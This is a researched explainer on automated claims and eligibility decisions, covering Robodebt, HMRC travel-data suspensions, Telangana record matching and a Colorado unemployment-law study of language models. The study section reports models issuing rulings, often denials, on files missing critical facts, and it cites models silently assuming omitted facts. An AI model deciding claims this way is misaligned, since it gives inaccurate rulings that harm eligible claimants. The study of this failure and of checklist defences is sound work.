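# Automated Claims and Eligibility Decisions Without Validation: How They Fail and Which Checkpoints Help

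## How claims are decided automatically, and what validation means

Insurers and public benefit agencies use software to approve, deny, suspend and reclaim payments. A claim is a request for a payment or service under an insurance policy or public benefit programme. An eligibility decision determines whether a person meets the conditions for a benefit, at application or renewal. A decision is fully automated when no person examines the case before it is issued. Insurers call this straight-through processing. Much automation is only partial, where software reads documents, compares records or suggests an answer, and an employee approves the result.

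The number of these decisions is about to rise in the United States. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, has mostly processed renewals every 12 months. From January 2027, 41 states must process them every six months for adults who gained coverage under the Affordable Care Act, and must check most of these adults against a new work requirement (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, 2026). According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), agencies are giving some of the extra work to AI instead of caseworkers.

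### The path of a claim

A hypothetical home care aide applies for Medicaid after her employer cuts her hours. The first step is intake, in which she fills in an online form and the agency opens a case. Thirteen states run chatbots that answer Medicaid questions on their agencies' websites, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Some health insurers have automated intake for prior authorization, the approval an insurer must give before treatment.

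Then the agency gathers evidence about her income and household, partly from other programmes. Brooks and colleagues found that 34 states routinely update Medicaid records with verified information from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people buy food. The aide also uploads her pay stubs. In five states, AI extracts details such as income or Social Security numbers from such uploads.

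Applying the rule often means just comparing the applicant's income with the limit. An insurer's rule can be harder to apply because it may depend on a diagnosis or earlier treatment. States vary a good deal in how many decisions they automate. In 2025, 13 states could not decide a new Medicaid application automatically in real time, and eight more did so for under 10% of applications, according to KFF, a health policy research group. Automation is more advanced for renewals. In 29 states, the system itself completes over half of the renewals based on data the agency already holds, according to the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025).

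A notice tells the aide the outcome. If a data check suggests that an enrollee no longer qualifies, the state must send a termination notice at least ten days before it closes the case. Only nine states allow 30 days or more for a reply.

The payer then issues the payment and, if it later concludes that it paid too much, seeks to recover the excess. Some agencies want software to make a final check before payment. Michigan plans to have an AI tool scan every SNAP case at that point, whereas staff can review relatively few by hand, according to News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*.

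The last step is appeal, where the claimant contests the outcome. Software has a small role in appeals so far. Two states use AI to transcribe caseworker notes and hearings.

### Four kinds of automation

People use "AI" for very different machinery. Four kinds matter for claims:

- Fixed rules, which a programmer writes out in advance. In 44 states the Medicaid system closes a case on or soon after the renewal date if no renewal information has arrived.
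- Matching against other databases. Thirty states regularly compare their Medicaid enrollees with the federal file of deaths.
- Statistical scores, which estimate from past cases how likely something is in a new one. Twenty-one state SNAP agencies use predictive analytics to pick out cases at high risk of a payment error.
- Large language models that read documents. European insurers use them to extract data from invoices and medical reports.

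Fixed rules, database matches, scores and language models go wrong in different ways. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and anyone with access can read it, but that helps only if someone does. Axios reports that Kevin De Liban, the lawyer for claimants who sued over the algorithm Arkansas used to set home care hours, found that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. A database match is only as reliable as the link between the two records. A score describes a class of similar cases, so it can justify a closer look at one person's file but proves nothing about that person. A language model can produce a figure that appears nowhere in the document.

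Real systems chain these methods together. For example, a model reads a pay stub, a match compares the figure with wage records, and a fixed rule closes the case. By the time the rule runs, a figure the model misread looks like any other fact in the file.

### How widely insurers and agencies use them

The most detailed figures on insurers come from US state regulators, who surveyed 93 health insurers, with responses due in January 2025. Their national association, the NAIC, published the *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* that May. Of the companies surveyed, 84% reported using AI somewhere in the business, including in marketing. Of the 76 that sell individual policies, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and nine (12%) to deny them. Only 29 companies had an approval tool in production, and four had a denial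 tool.

The low figure for denials is weak evidence of how many denials are automatic, because the survey's definition of AI excluded fixed rules and deterministic scorecards. A program that rejects every claim filed after a deadline, for example, would not count. The figure shows only that few insurers reported using machine learning to produce denials.

The regulators also asked how much of each company's AI runs with no human involved. Of 84 companies, 54 said none, 27 said 5% or less, and three said 20% or more. These are percentages of algorithms, not of claims, and one algorithm can decide a very large number of claims. One insurer objected to the wording, asking, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?"

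Insurers want faster approvals. They told regulators in August 2025 that real-time approvals for complete files should rise from about 20% to 80% in 2027, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025).

The European insurance regulator EIOPA (2026) surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, which includes language models. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and 64% of the uses were internal, such as data extraction. Mitton and Smith (2026) note in *Generative AI EU Market Survey* that about another 23% plan to start within three years and that keeping a human in the loop remains a core principle.

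In the US, 22 states use AI in Medicaid, 15 of them for eligibility and enrollment. Interest is broader in SNAP. *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*, a May and June 2026 survey by APHSA, the association of state and local human services agencies, with the Urban Institute, found that 32 of the 39 state agencies that responded were using or considering AI or automation to reduce payment errors. Sixteen already had tools that flag high-risk cases for another look. Flagging a case does not decide it, and in August 2025 SNAP policy did not allow agencies to use AI for decision-making at all, according to APHSA's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2025).

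### Two kinds of error, and who has to prove what

A wrongful denial is an adverse decision against someone who met the conditions. Adverse decisions include refusals, reductions, suspensions, demands for repayment and findings of fraud. A wrongful approval is a payment or award to someone who did not meet the conditions.

A wrongful denial harms the claimant immediately. Axios reports that people can go months without payment even if they later regain eligibility. A wrongful approval first costs the payer money, which comes from taxpayers or other policyholders. It can also harm the claimant later, if the payer asks for the money back after she has spent it.

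SNAP's payment error rate is the sum of dollars overpaid and underpaid, as a share of all benefits issued. It excludes wrongly rejected applicants because they receive no benefits, a gap that the Brookings Institution has pointed out, according to News From The States. An agency could therefore improve its rate while turning away more people who qualify.

Which error a system tends to make depends heavily on who carries the burden of proof, the duty to establish a disputed fact. That party loses when the evidence is missing or unclear. Lawmakers can shift the burden openly. From January 2028, US states must check Medicaid enrollees against the death file at least quarterly. The law lets them treat a match as proof of death without contacting the person, although they must restore coverage if the person is alive. Agencies can also shift the burden by policy. 29 of 38 SNAP agencies told APHSA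 that they were reducing, or considering reducing, their reliance on claimants' own statements.

Software can shift the burden of proof onto a claimant with no change in law or policy. Suppose the aide gets her coverage and, at her first renewal, mails her pay stubs on time, but the envelope sits unopened in the agency's mail room. On the renewal date, the system finds no entry in her file and closes the case. She met her legal duty to return the information, but because of the agency's backlog, she must now show that she sent it.

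Mismatched data can have the same effect. Axios notes that a small discrepancy, such as slightly different income figures on two aid applications, can push eligible people off a programme. The discrepancy shows that one record is wrong or out of date, but not which one. If the programme treats every mismatch as ineligibility, the claimant has to explain it. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this on a national scale when it raised welfare debts from averaged income data and left recipients to disprove them. Michigan's MiDAS system did something similar with findings of unemployment fraud.

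### Validation is about the case, accuracy about the average

For a claim, validation is evidence that the decision is supported in that particular case. The file must contain each fact the rule requires, with a source, and there must be reason to think the source concerns the right person and period. Together, the facts must lead to the outcome.

In an example with invented figures, the income limit is $1,800 a month, and the aide's pay stub shows $1,450 for the month and $9,800 for the year to date. A language model records the $9,800 as her monthly income. The rule then works as its programmer intended, compares $9,800 with $1,800 and denies the claim. The denial is wrong even if the model is very accurate on pay stubs in general. To validate it, a person or another program would have to find the number on the stub and read the label beside it.

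Insurers and vendors more often measure average accuracy, the share of all decisions that a system gets right. A system that is 98% accurate over 100,000 claims still makes 2,000 errors, and the average does not show where they fall. Suppose that 4,000 of the claimants have more than one employer, and that the system gets half of their cases wrong and everyone else's right:

(0.96 × 100%) + (0.04 × 50%) = 98%

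A claimant with two employers has a 50% chance of a wrong decision, while a claimant with one has none. The overall error rate would be the same if the errors were spread evenly across all claimants.

Decisions can be highly accurate even when nobody has looked at any evidence. If 98,000 of the 100,000 claimants meet the conditions, a program that approves everyone is 98% accurate. Its 2,000 errors are all wrongful approvals, and it has validated none of its decisions, including the 98,000 that happen to be right. A careful reviewer may also validate a claim and still decide it wrongly because the pay stub was forged. Validation lowers the risk of error and leaves a record that others can check, but it doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

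Average accuracy is useful for some purposes, such as comparing two products before an agency buys one, but it can't replace evidence about a single person. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that, of the 84 health insurers in the regulators' survey, 69 documented the accuracy of their models' outcomes, 64 documented error analysis, and 64 documented "model validation". The last term can be confusing because it refers to tests of the model as a whole. An insurer can do all of this conscientiously and still deny a claim because of a misread number.

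The claimant is often the person best placed to spot such a number. When the 84 insurers were asked whether consumers can correct data outside the scope of the US credit-reporting law, 37 said yes for prior authorization, four said no, and 43 gave neither answer.

### Checkpoints, validation gates and evidence sampling

A checkpoint is a fixed point in the process where a case must pass a stated test before it moves on. The test can be as simple as checking that the form is signed. A validation gate is a stricter checkpoint that blocks a decision until the required evidence is present and a person or a system has checked it.

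Medicaid renewals are a partial example. To stop the automatic closures described above, 38 states, up from 33 a year earlier, now flag renewal papers that arrive by any route and take those cases out of the closure queue. Brooks and colleagues list the routes as online accounts, email, post, call centres and local offices. The flag protects the aide only once somebody has logged her envelope, so the closure still goes ahead if the envelope is in the mail room.

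Engineers would say that this gate fails open. In a fail-closed system, a missing or failed check blocks the automatic decision instead of letting it through. For renewals, a case would stay open until staff had confirmed that they had searched every route and found nothing.

When a check fails, a fail-closed system defers the case instead of making an automatic decision, whether approval or denial. It identifies the missing fact and passes the case to a person or back to the claimant. A program that denies every claim with a missing document does not fail closed, even if it looks cautious, because it still issues adverse decisions based on a gap in the file. Deferral means that the claimant waits for an answer and someone else has to resolve the case.

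Evidence sampling, unlike gates, happens after the decision. Reviewers re-examine the evidence in a random sample of decided cases to estimate how many decisions were wrong. In the invented system with 2,000 errors, a sample of 400 cases would contain about eight wrong decisions, enough to put the error rate between roughly 1% and 4%. All eight would come from the about 16 sampled claimants with more than one employer, but the reviewers would notice that only if they had recorded how many employers each person had.

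## Checking that the data can prove what the rule asks

A payer can hold an accurate record and still decide a claim wrongly if the record doesn't measure what the rule requires. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. Many of those debts came from annual income totals that employers had reported to the tax office. The law required fortnightly earnings figures, which even a correct annual total could not provide.

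### How Robodebt turned tax records into debts

Australian income support depends on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn nothing. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. For years the department had compared these declarations with tax office data and used the differences to choose files for review.

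The Royal Commission's overview, in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes the older process. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

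Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the work that came after it. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015, to start with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. After pilots in 2015, the department launched the full online system in September 2016. By the run-up to Christmas, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law magazine LSJ. The department's officers had previously reviewed about that many discrepancies in a year.

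The notice gave the employer's income figure and told the person to explain the discrepancy online. If she did not reply or could not explain it, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which could be the whole financial year. Wherever the average exceeded the amount she could earn before losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department could add a 10% penalty. It took the money from her current benefit or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

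Confirming the figure had the same result as ignoring the letter. Some people recognised the employer's name and their earnings for the year and confirmed both. Nobody warned them that the software would then average the total and bill them for a debt.

The department had reason to expect that most people would not reply, because only about 40% made contact in the 2015 pilots. Many had stopped receiving benefits years before, and the letters went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Anyone who wanted to dispute a debt might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

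### The averaging error, worked through

Deanna Amato, whose court case led to the end of the scheme, worked full-time for the first six months of a tax year, then left her job to study and claimed a student benefit for the other six. The department averaged her wages over all 12 months, as she told the Royal Commission in evidence quoted by Austaxpolicy.

A simplified version with invented figures shows the size of the error. Someone earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefit. She correctly declares no income during those 13 fortnights. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, and averaging gives:

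$13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 a fortnight

Suppose the benefit rules disregard the first $150 of income each fortnight and take away 50 cents for every further dollar. The supposed overpayment is then:

($500 − $150) × 0.50 = $175 a fortnight

$175 × 13 fortnights on benefit = $2,275

With the 10% penalty, the department would demand $2,502.50 from someone who owes nothing.

Averaging can also produce a debt that is correct or too small. Everyone in the table below earned $13,000 in the year, spent 13 fortnights on benefit and declared no income in that time. The benefit is at least $425 a fortnight.

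| When the person earned the $13,000 | Debt from averaging | Real debt |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a fortnight before going on benefit, nothing after | $2,275 | $0 |
| $500 a fortnight all year | $2,275 | $2,275 |
| Nothing before going on benefit, $1,000 a fortnight after | $2,275 | $5,525 |

All three have the same tax record, so checking it further could not tell them apart, but a payslip for any fortnight on benefit would.

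Averaging did more damage because very few recipients earned steady wages. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the Royal Commission on people who received benefits between 2010 and 2019. Among those with any income, earnings were stable over the financial year for under 3% of young people on youth payments, around 5% of people on unemployment and student payments, and between 5% and 10% of people on parenting payments. More than 80% of those whose income varied had periods when it was over $200 a fortnight above or below their average.

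### How the scheme ended, and what it cost

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which made benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department went ahead despite this advice, and the proposal that went to Cabinet left averaging out and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A validation gate at this point would have taken little effort, since it had to settle only whether an annual average could establish fortnightly income under the act, a question the department's lawyers had already addressed.

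Later checks failed too. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), the department paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, but in April the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. A tribunal had found the opposite in an individual case on 8 March. LSJ reports that the departments had no system for reviewing such decisions and in effect ignored them.

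The scheme stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In Amato's case, the Federal Court then ordered, with the government's consent, that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt, according to a Senate committee report excerpted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022). In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based solely on averages. On 29 May 2020 it announced refunds for every debt based even partly on averaging, and the agency later cancelled what people still owed, according to an Ombudsman's report reproduced by barnoldlaw (2021).

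The government had by then wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. A first class action settlement led to about $112 million in payments in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the first payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028. About 125,000 people registered. The scheme was part of a budget package that was supposed to save $1.7 billion. The scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

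The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and business rules that independent experts could inspect. It also recommended legal advice on the whole data exchange between the tax office and the benefits agency. The government accepted 56 recommendations, in full or in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people of corruption and referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible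 evidence.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, used travel records to decide whether parents receiving child benefit still lived in the country. The benefit is for UK residents, with a few exceptions, but parents don't have to reconfirm their eligibility until a child turns 16, so some kept receiving payments after moving abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to identify claimants who appeared to have left for 12 weeks or more.

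The data came mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, so they included people who cancelled or never boarded. They covered only air travel, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. So did people who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned by land through Ireland. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the records were a starting point for enquiries and could not determine residence on their own.

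In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that a person still worked in the UK, and dropped 527 of 4,183 matches on that basis. HMRC then suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove they lived in the country. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries, and took this as support for suspending payments immediately. But the pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 families who turned out to be eligible.

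When the full rollout began in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, because the experienced staff were not available and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The Home Office data now went back five years instead of one, a change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some of the flagged absences dated from before the child was born.

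By October, HMRC had suspended payments in 23,794 cases. As of April 2026, it had found 38% of these claimants ineligible and cleared 59%, or 14,156 people, with the rest still open. Neither share is exact. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which may have cleared some who had left the UK. It also ended payments to people who did not respond, some of whom may still have lived there.

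The missing payroll check explains only part of the harm. When HMRC brought back a simpler version in October, it cleared 5,327 people, about 38% of all those eventually cleared. It missed other eligible claimants, such as self-employed people, whom payroll records don't cover. Of the remaining claimants, 9,010 were ineligible and 8,829 were eligible, so about half the matches left after the payroll check were wrong.

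HMRC told the auditors that staff, rather than software alone, made each decision to suspend. But the staff were working from a record that could not show whether the parent had come home.

### Records of the wrong person in Telangana

A record can also be correct but belong to someone else. The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika, which draws on as many as 30 government databases, to check whether households qualify for welfare, including subsidised food. A household with a car is not eligible for a food card.

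These databases record names and addresses inconsistently, so the system has to estimate which records describe the same person, a technique called entity resolution. Amnesty International (2024) explains that such software first cleans the data and discards pairs of records that clearly don't match. It then scores the remaining pairs for similarity and links those above a set threshold. Samagra Vedika appears to compare names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names, but some databases lack some of these fields. Lowering the threshold catches more true matches but also merges more records of different people. Amnesty argues that a government that buys such a system to save money has an incentive to accept more false matches.

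The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes how Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, lost her subsidised food. An algorithm had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, but nobody visited her home. With help from a local non-profit, she found the car's registration number and traced its real owner. The officials admitted the mistake, then refused her again, saying her family's income was too high, which the article disputes.

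It is hard to establish how often this happens. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, but the system entered the food programme only in 2016, so it cannot account for all of them. The News Minute reports that in April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify the cancelled cards in the field and said the state should have been more cautious before cancelling them. By that July the state had processed 205,734 applications for re-verification and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The applicants were not a random sample of households that lost cards, and the figure covers every reason for a wrongful cancellation.

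Telangana says that the system assigns a car or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of those errors. Outsiders can't check this because the state refused to release the source code. Amnesty spent a year trying to audit the company's general-purpose matching software, but the cost of access prevented it. The state has since used the system for new food cards, according to South First.

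### A test for each data source

Anyone who plans to base an adverse decision on a data source should first write down the exact fact the rule requires, including the person, period and unit, and then compare it with what the source records. The source is good enough only if every history consistent with the record leads to the same decision. Robodebt fails this test because a total of $13,000 in tax records is consistent with both no debt and a debt of $5,525.

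Suppose the agency in the earlier examples has a new source, quarterly wage records held under the home care aide's Social Security number. Her employer paid her $2,300 in January, $2,300 in February and, after cutting her hours, $1,450 in March (again, invented figures). The record shows $6,050 for the quarter, an average of about $2,017 a month. That is over the $1,800 limit, although her current income is well below it. The record covers the right person and the right quantity, wages, but the wrong period. The agency needs her March pay stub before it can deny the claim.

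The same record might settle the income question in her favour. If it showed $1,700 for the whole quarter, she could not have earned more than $1,800 from that employer in any month. The agency would still need to know about any other income, but a coarse record can support some automatic approvals even when it cannot support a denial.

Missing records need separate attention because software easily treats an empty field as a fact. HMRC's data had no return flight for some parents who had come home by sea, and Robodebt treated an unanswered letter as acceptance of the averaged income. An agency has to know that the source would have contained a record if the fact were true before it counts a missing record against someone. Payroll data don't meet this condition for self-employed people, so a missing payroll record doesn't prove that someone fails a work requirement, such as Nebraska's for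 Medicaid.

The table applies the test to sources from this section and the previous one. The last column lists evidence that should be in the file before an adverse decision.

| Source | What it leaves open | Second source needed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income from the tax office | How much the person earned in each fortnight on benefit | Payslips or the employer's payroll for those fortnights |
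| Airline passenger data | Whether the person travelled, and whether they came back another way | Ferry and rail records, payroll data and the claimant's own evidence |
| Car register linked by name | Whether the owner is the claimant or someone with a similar name | The registered owner's date of birth and address, or a home visit |
| Match with a file of deaths | Whether the file has the right person | Contact with the enrollee or household, or a death certificate |
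| No renewal form in the case file | Whether the form arrived and nobody logged it | A search of the mail room and every other route |

The second source has to be independent of the first. If two databases take their information from the same employer report, their agreement doesn't show that the report is correct.

### When a match should start an enquiry

Data matching does find real overpayments, as officials who defend it point out. HMRC's first rollout identified about 9,000 ineligible claimants and saved an estimated £60 million, and the auditors urged HMRC not to be deterred from trying new methods. Early reports made the match look much worse than it was, because HMRC took longer to confirm ineligible cases than to clear eligible parents. When The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* gave an interim count, HMRC had confirmed only 1,019 people as ineligible. Telangana's officials also argue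 that the older system of in-person inspections was opaque and open to corruption.

A payer need not act on a match alone. Like a risk score, a match can show which files to check, and the savings come from the ineligible people an enquiry then finds. HMRC's second rollout began in March 2026 with only 50 new cases a week. HMRC restored the payroll check at the start, added sea and rail data, and removed Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It now gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends anything.

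The extra month costs little. At 2026–27 rates, child benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, or about £117 a month. Had HMRC waited a month before suspending the 9,010 claimants it found ineligible, it would have paid roughly £1.1 million more if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. That is 2% to 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to reclaim some of the extra money. The eligible families who replied within the month would have kept receiving payments without a break.

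A match can close an enquiry in some cases, most clearly when it favours the claimant. HMRC, for example, automatically restored payments to people whose payroll records showed continuing work in the UK. The payer has to accept that this will wrongly approve a few people who work for a British employer from abroad. For an adverse decision, the match would have to record the exact fact the rule depends on, be linked to the person by more than a similar name, and leave no room for an ordinary explanation. The claimant should also have had a fair chance to answer a question about that fact. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the department asked people about an annual total when it needed to know their pay in particular fortnights.

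Some people will never answer, and a payer can't leave every such case open forever. In Australia's older process, when the recipient could not settle the discrepancy, the compliance officer used legal powers to get detailed pay records from the employer. The department could then establish what the person had earned even without a reply.

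## Checking that the file holds enough facts to decide

A claim file can lack the fact that determines the decision even when every record in it is reliable. In unemployment insurance, which supports people who lose work through no fault of their own, that fact is often the reason someone left the job. Claimants may not know which details matter legally, and employers may write "misconduct" without describing what happened. The adjudicator, who decides the claim, then has to question one or both of them before ruling.

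In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems recognise when someone needs to ask for more facts before deciding. Colorado's labour department gave the researchers its internal guides for adjudicators, and they wrote 250 questions on the state's unemployment law. In 56% of the questions they withheld one to four critical facts, so the right answer was that nobody could decide yet. They gave the questions and the same statutes, regulations and guides to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents.

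The systems decided 84% to 90% of complete cases correctly. On incomplete cases, Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each correctly deferred 8% of the time, Gemini 3 15% and GPT 5.2 30%, an average of 15%. The systems deferred least often when only one fact was missing. GPT 5.2 deferred in 70% of the cases that lacked four facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred in only 7% of those that lacked one.

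Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Those claimants would have had the burden of proof on a point that nobody had asked them about.

The prompt probably explains part of this, because it asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention deferral. The 15% therefore shows what these systems do by default, not the best they can do. But an agency could easily write a similar prompt.

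### Why a model with the right law still guesses

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model the relevant documents along with each question. This supplies the rule but adds no facts about the case, and no step in the process requires the model to check the facts against the rule before it writes a ruling. The legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s did require this check, because they followed decision trees and stopped when a required fact was missing. They failed for other reasons, mainly that experts had to translate every provision by hand and the systems broke when the law changed.

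Training also favours guessing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) draws on earlier work that traces this to how developers grade their models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with no idea whether a claimant is eligible scores half a point on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know".

More reasoning doesn't reliably stop models from deciding when facts are missing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which models silently assumed values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time. In another experiment it cites, training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. The effect may depend on what the training rewards, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that abstention improved.

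### The SPEC method, step by step

Afane and colleagues propose a method called SPEC, short for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists, which makes the model list what is missing before it can rule. The system derives a set of requirements, R, from the law and guidance, and a set of facts, F, from the description of the case. The gap, G, is every requirement that the facts leave unsupported:

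G = {r in R : F does not adequately support r}

If G is empty, the system decides. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and names the missing facts.

"Unsupported" has to mean that the file leaves the question open. If the facts show that the claimant fails a requirement, the claimant is ineligible and there is no gap to fill. A builder should therefore record each requirement as met, failed or unknown. In practice, a gap blocks a decision only if it is critical, meaning that a statute or case law requires someone to fill it or that a plausible answer could change the outcome. The agency doesn't need to ask about other gaps.

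SPEC first retrieves the relevant passages whole, so that a requirement with several parts stays together. Three agents, which are separate calls to the language model with different instructions, then work in sequence:

1. The first agent turns the passages into a checklist of statutory elements, considerations from the guide and principles from case law. It does not assess the case.
2. The second compares each item with the facts. It marks the item as satisfied and quotes the supporting passage, or marks it as unaddressed and judges whether the gap is critical. If the claimant and employer disagree on a decisive point, that counts as a critical gap.
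3. The third reviews the work of the other two. It can reject an item that the second agent accepted, or dismiss a gap because the stated facts reasonably imply the answer. It then recommends deciding or deferring.

One of the study's cases concerns a worker who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer said the cut was permanent and due to budget constraints. The going local rate was $32 to $38. A cut of 29%, to well below the local rate, looks like a good reason to quit, and a model could easily approve the claim. But Colorado's guidance requires that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it, and it lists several things the adjudicator must consider. Applying SPEC's rules to the case gives roughly this checklist:

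| Item from the guidance | What the file contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cut was to regular pay, not just overtime or shift pay | Hourly rate fell from $35 to $25 | Satisfied |
| Whether it applied to everyone in the same class of job | Nothing | Critical gap |
| Whether similar workers accepted it | Nothing | Critical gap |
| The employer's finances and economic conditions | "Budget constraints", with no detail | Critical gap |
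| The worker objected and did not accept the new terms | Quit within a week | Refusal is a fair inference, but any objection is unstated |

The system should therefore defer and ask the employer who else took the cut, whether they accepted it and how the business was doing. It should also ask the worker whether she objected before leaving. The cut might be reasonable if the employer had cut everyone's pay in a downturn and the others had stayed, but that would be much harder to argue if it had cut only hers.

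### The price of stricter instructions

The obvious alternative to SPEC is to tell the model to defer. Afane and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that told the systems to check each statutory requirement and answer "inconclusive" if a critical fact was missing. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, stricter prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, stricter prompt |
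|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 88% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 68% | 30% | 90% |

GPT 5.2 became good at deferring but got about a third of the complete cases wrong. Sonnet 4.5 avoided that problem but still ruled on more than half of the cases it should have deferred. SPEC, running on Sonnet 4.5, scored 89% on both the complete cases and the ones that called for deferral.

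Adding standard reasoning techniques to the stricter prompt, such as step-by-step reasoning or a debate between several copies of the model, did not help. GPT 5.2 deferred correctly in only 49% to 64% of incomplete cases. With a further instruction to look for gaps, this rose to between 84% and 96%, but accuracy on complete cases fell to between 50% and 74%.

The researchers also removed parts of SPEC to see which mattered. Correct deferrals fell from 89% to 75% when one agent did all three jobs, to 70% when the second and third agents were merged, and to 73% when the first and second were merged. Replacing the prompts that SPEC writes for each case with fixed ones caused a smaller drop, to 83%. These results support separating the three jobs more clearly than they support the importance of any one job. The researchers conclude that the independent reviewer matters most, but the single-agent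 version has no independent reviewer either and did slightly better than both two-agent versions. The largest gap between these versions, five percentage points, is only about seven cases.

How much SPEC gains over a strict prompt depends on how many files are incomplete. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which real adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims, and they expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in practice than in their test. That is true against the standard prompt. Against GPT 5.2 with the stricter prompt, the advantage would shrink from nine points to about two, if the test results carried over:

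GPT 5.2: (0.13 × 68%) + (0.87 × 90%) ≈ 87%

SPEC: (0.13 × 89%) + (0.87 × 89%) = 89%

Under the same assumption, 870 of 1,000 claims would be incomplete, and SPEC would wrongly decide 11% of them, or about 96. It would correctly decide about 116 of the 130 complete ones. More than 40% of the decisions it issued would be on files missing a critical fact. The true share is probably lower, because adjudicators may ask questions that turn out not to matter. Still, a gate that is right 89% of the time is too weak to be the only check when most files arrive incomplete.

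The study has other limits. The researchers made the incomplete cases by deleting facts cleanly, whereas real files are full of vague and disputed statements. The questions cover only one state's law. SPEC also accepts any stated fact that nothing else in the case contradicts, so it can take a false statement as the missing fact. It deferred more readily with GPT 5.2 and ruled more readily with Gemini 3, so an agency that changes models has to test again.

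### Do newer models defer better?

The models in the Colorado study are now about a year old. The strongest recent models are better at asking for missing facts, though not reliably so.

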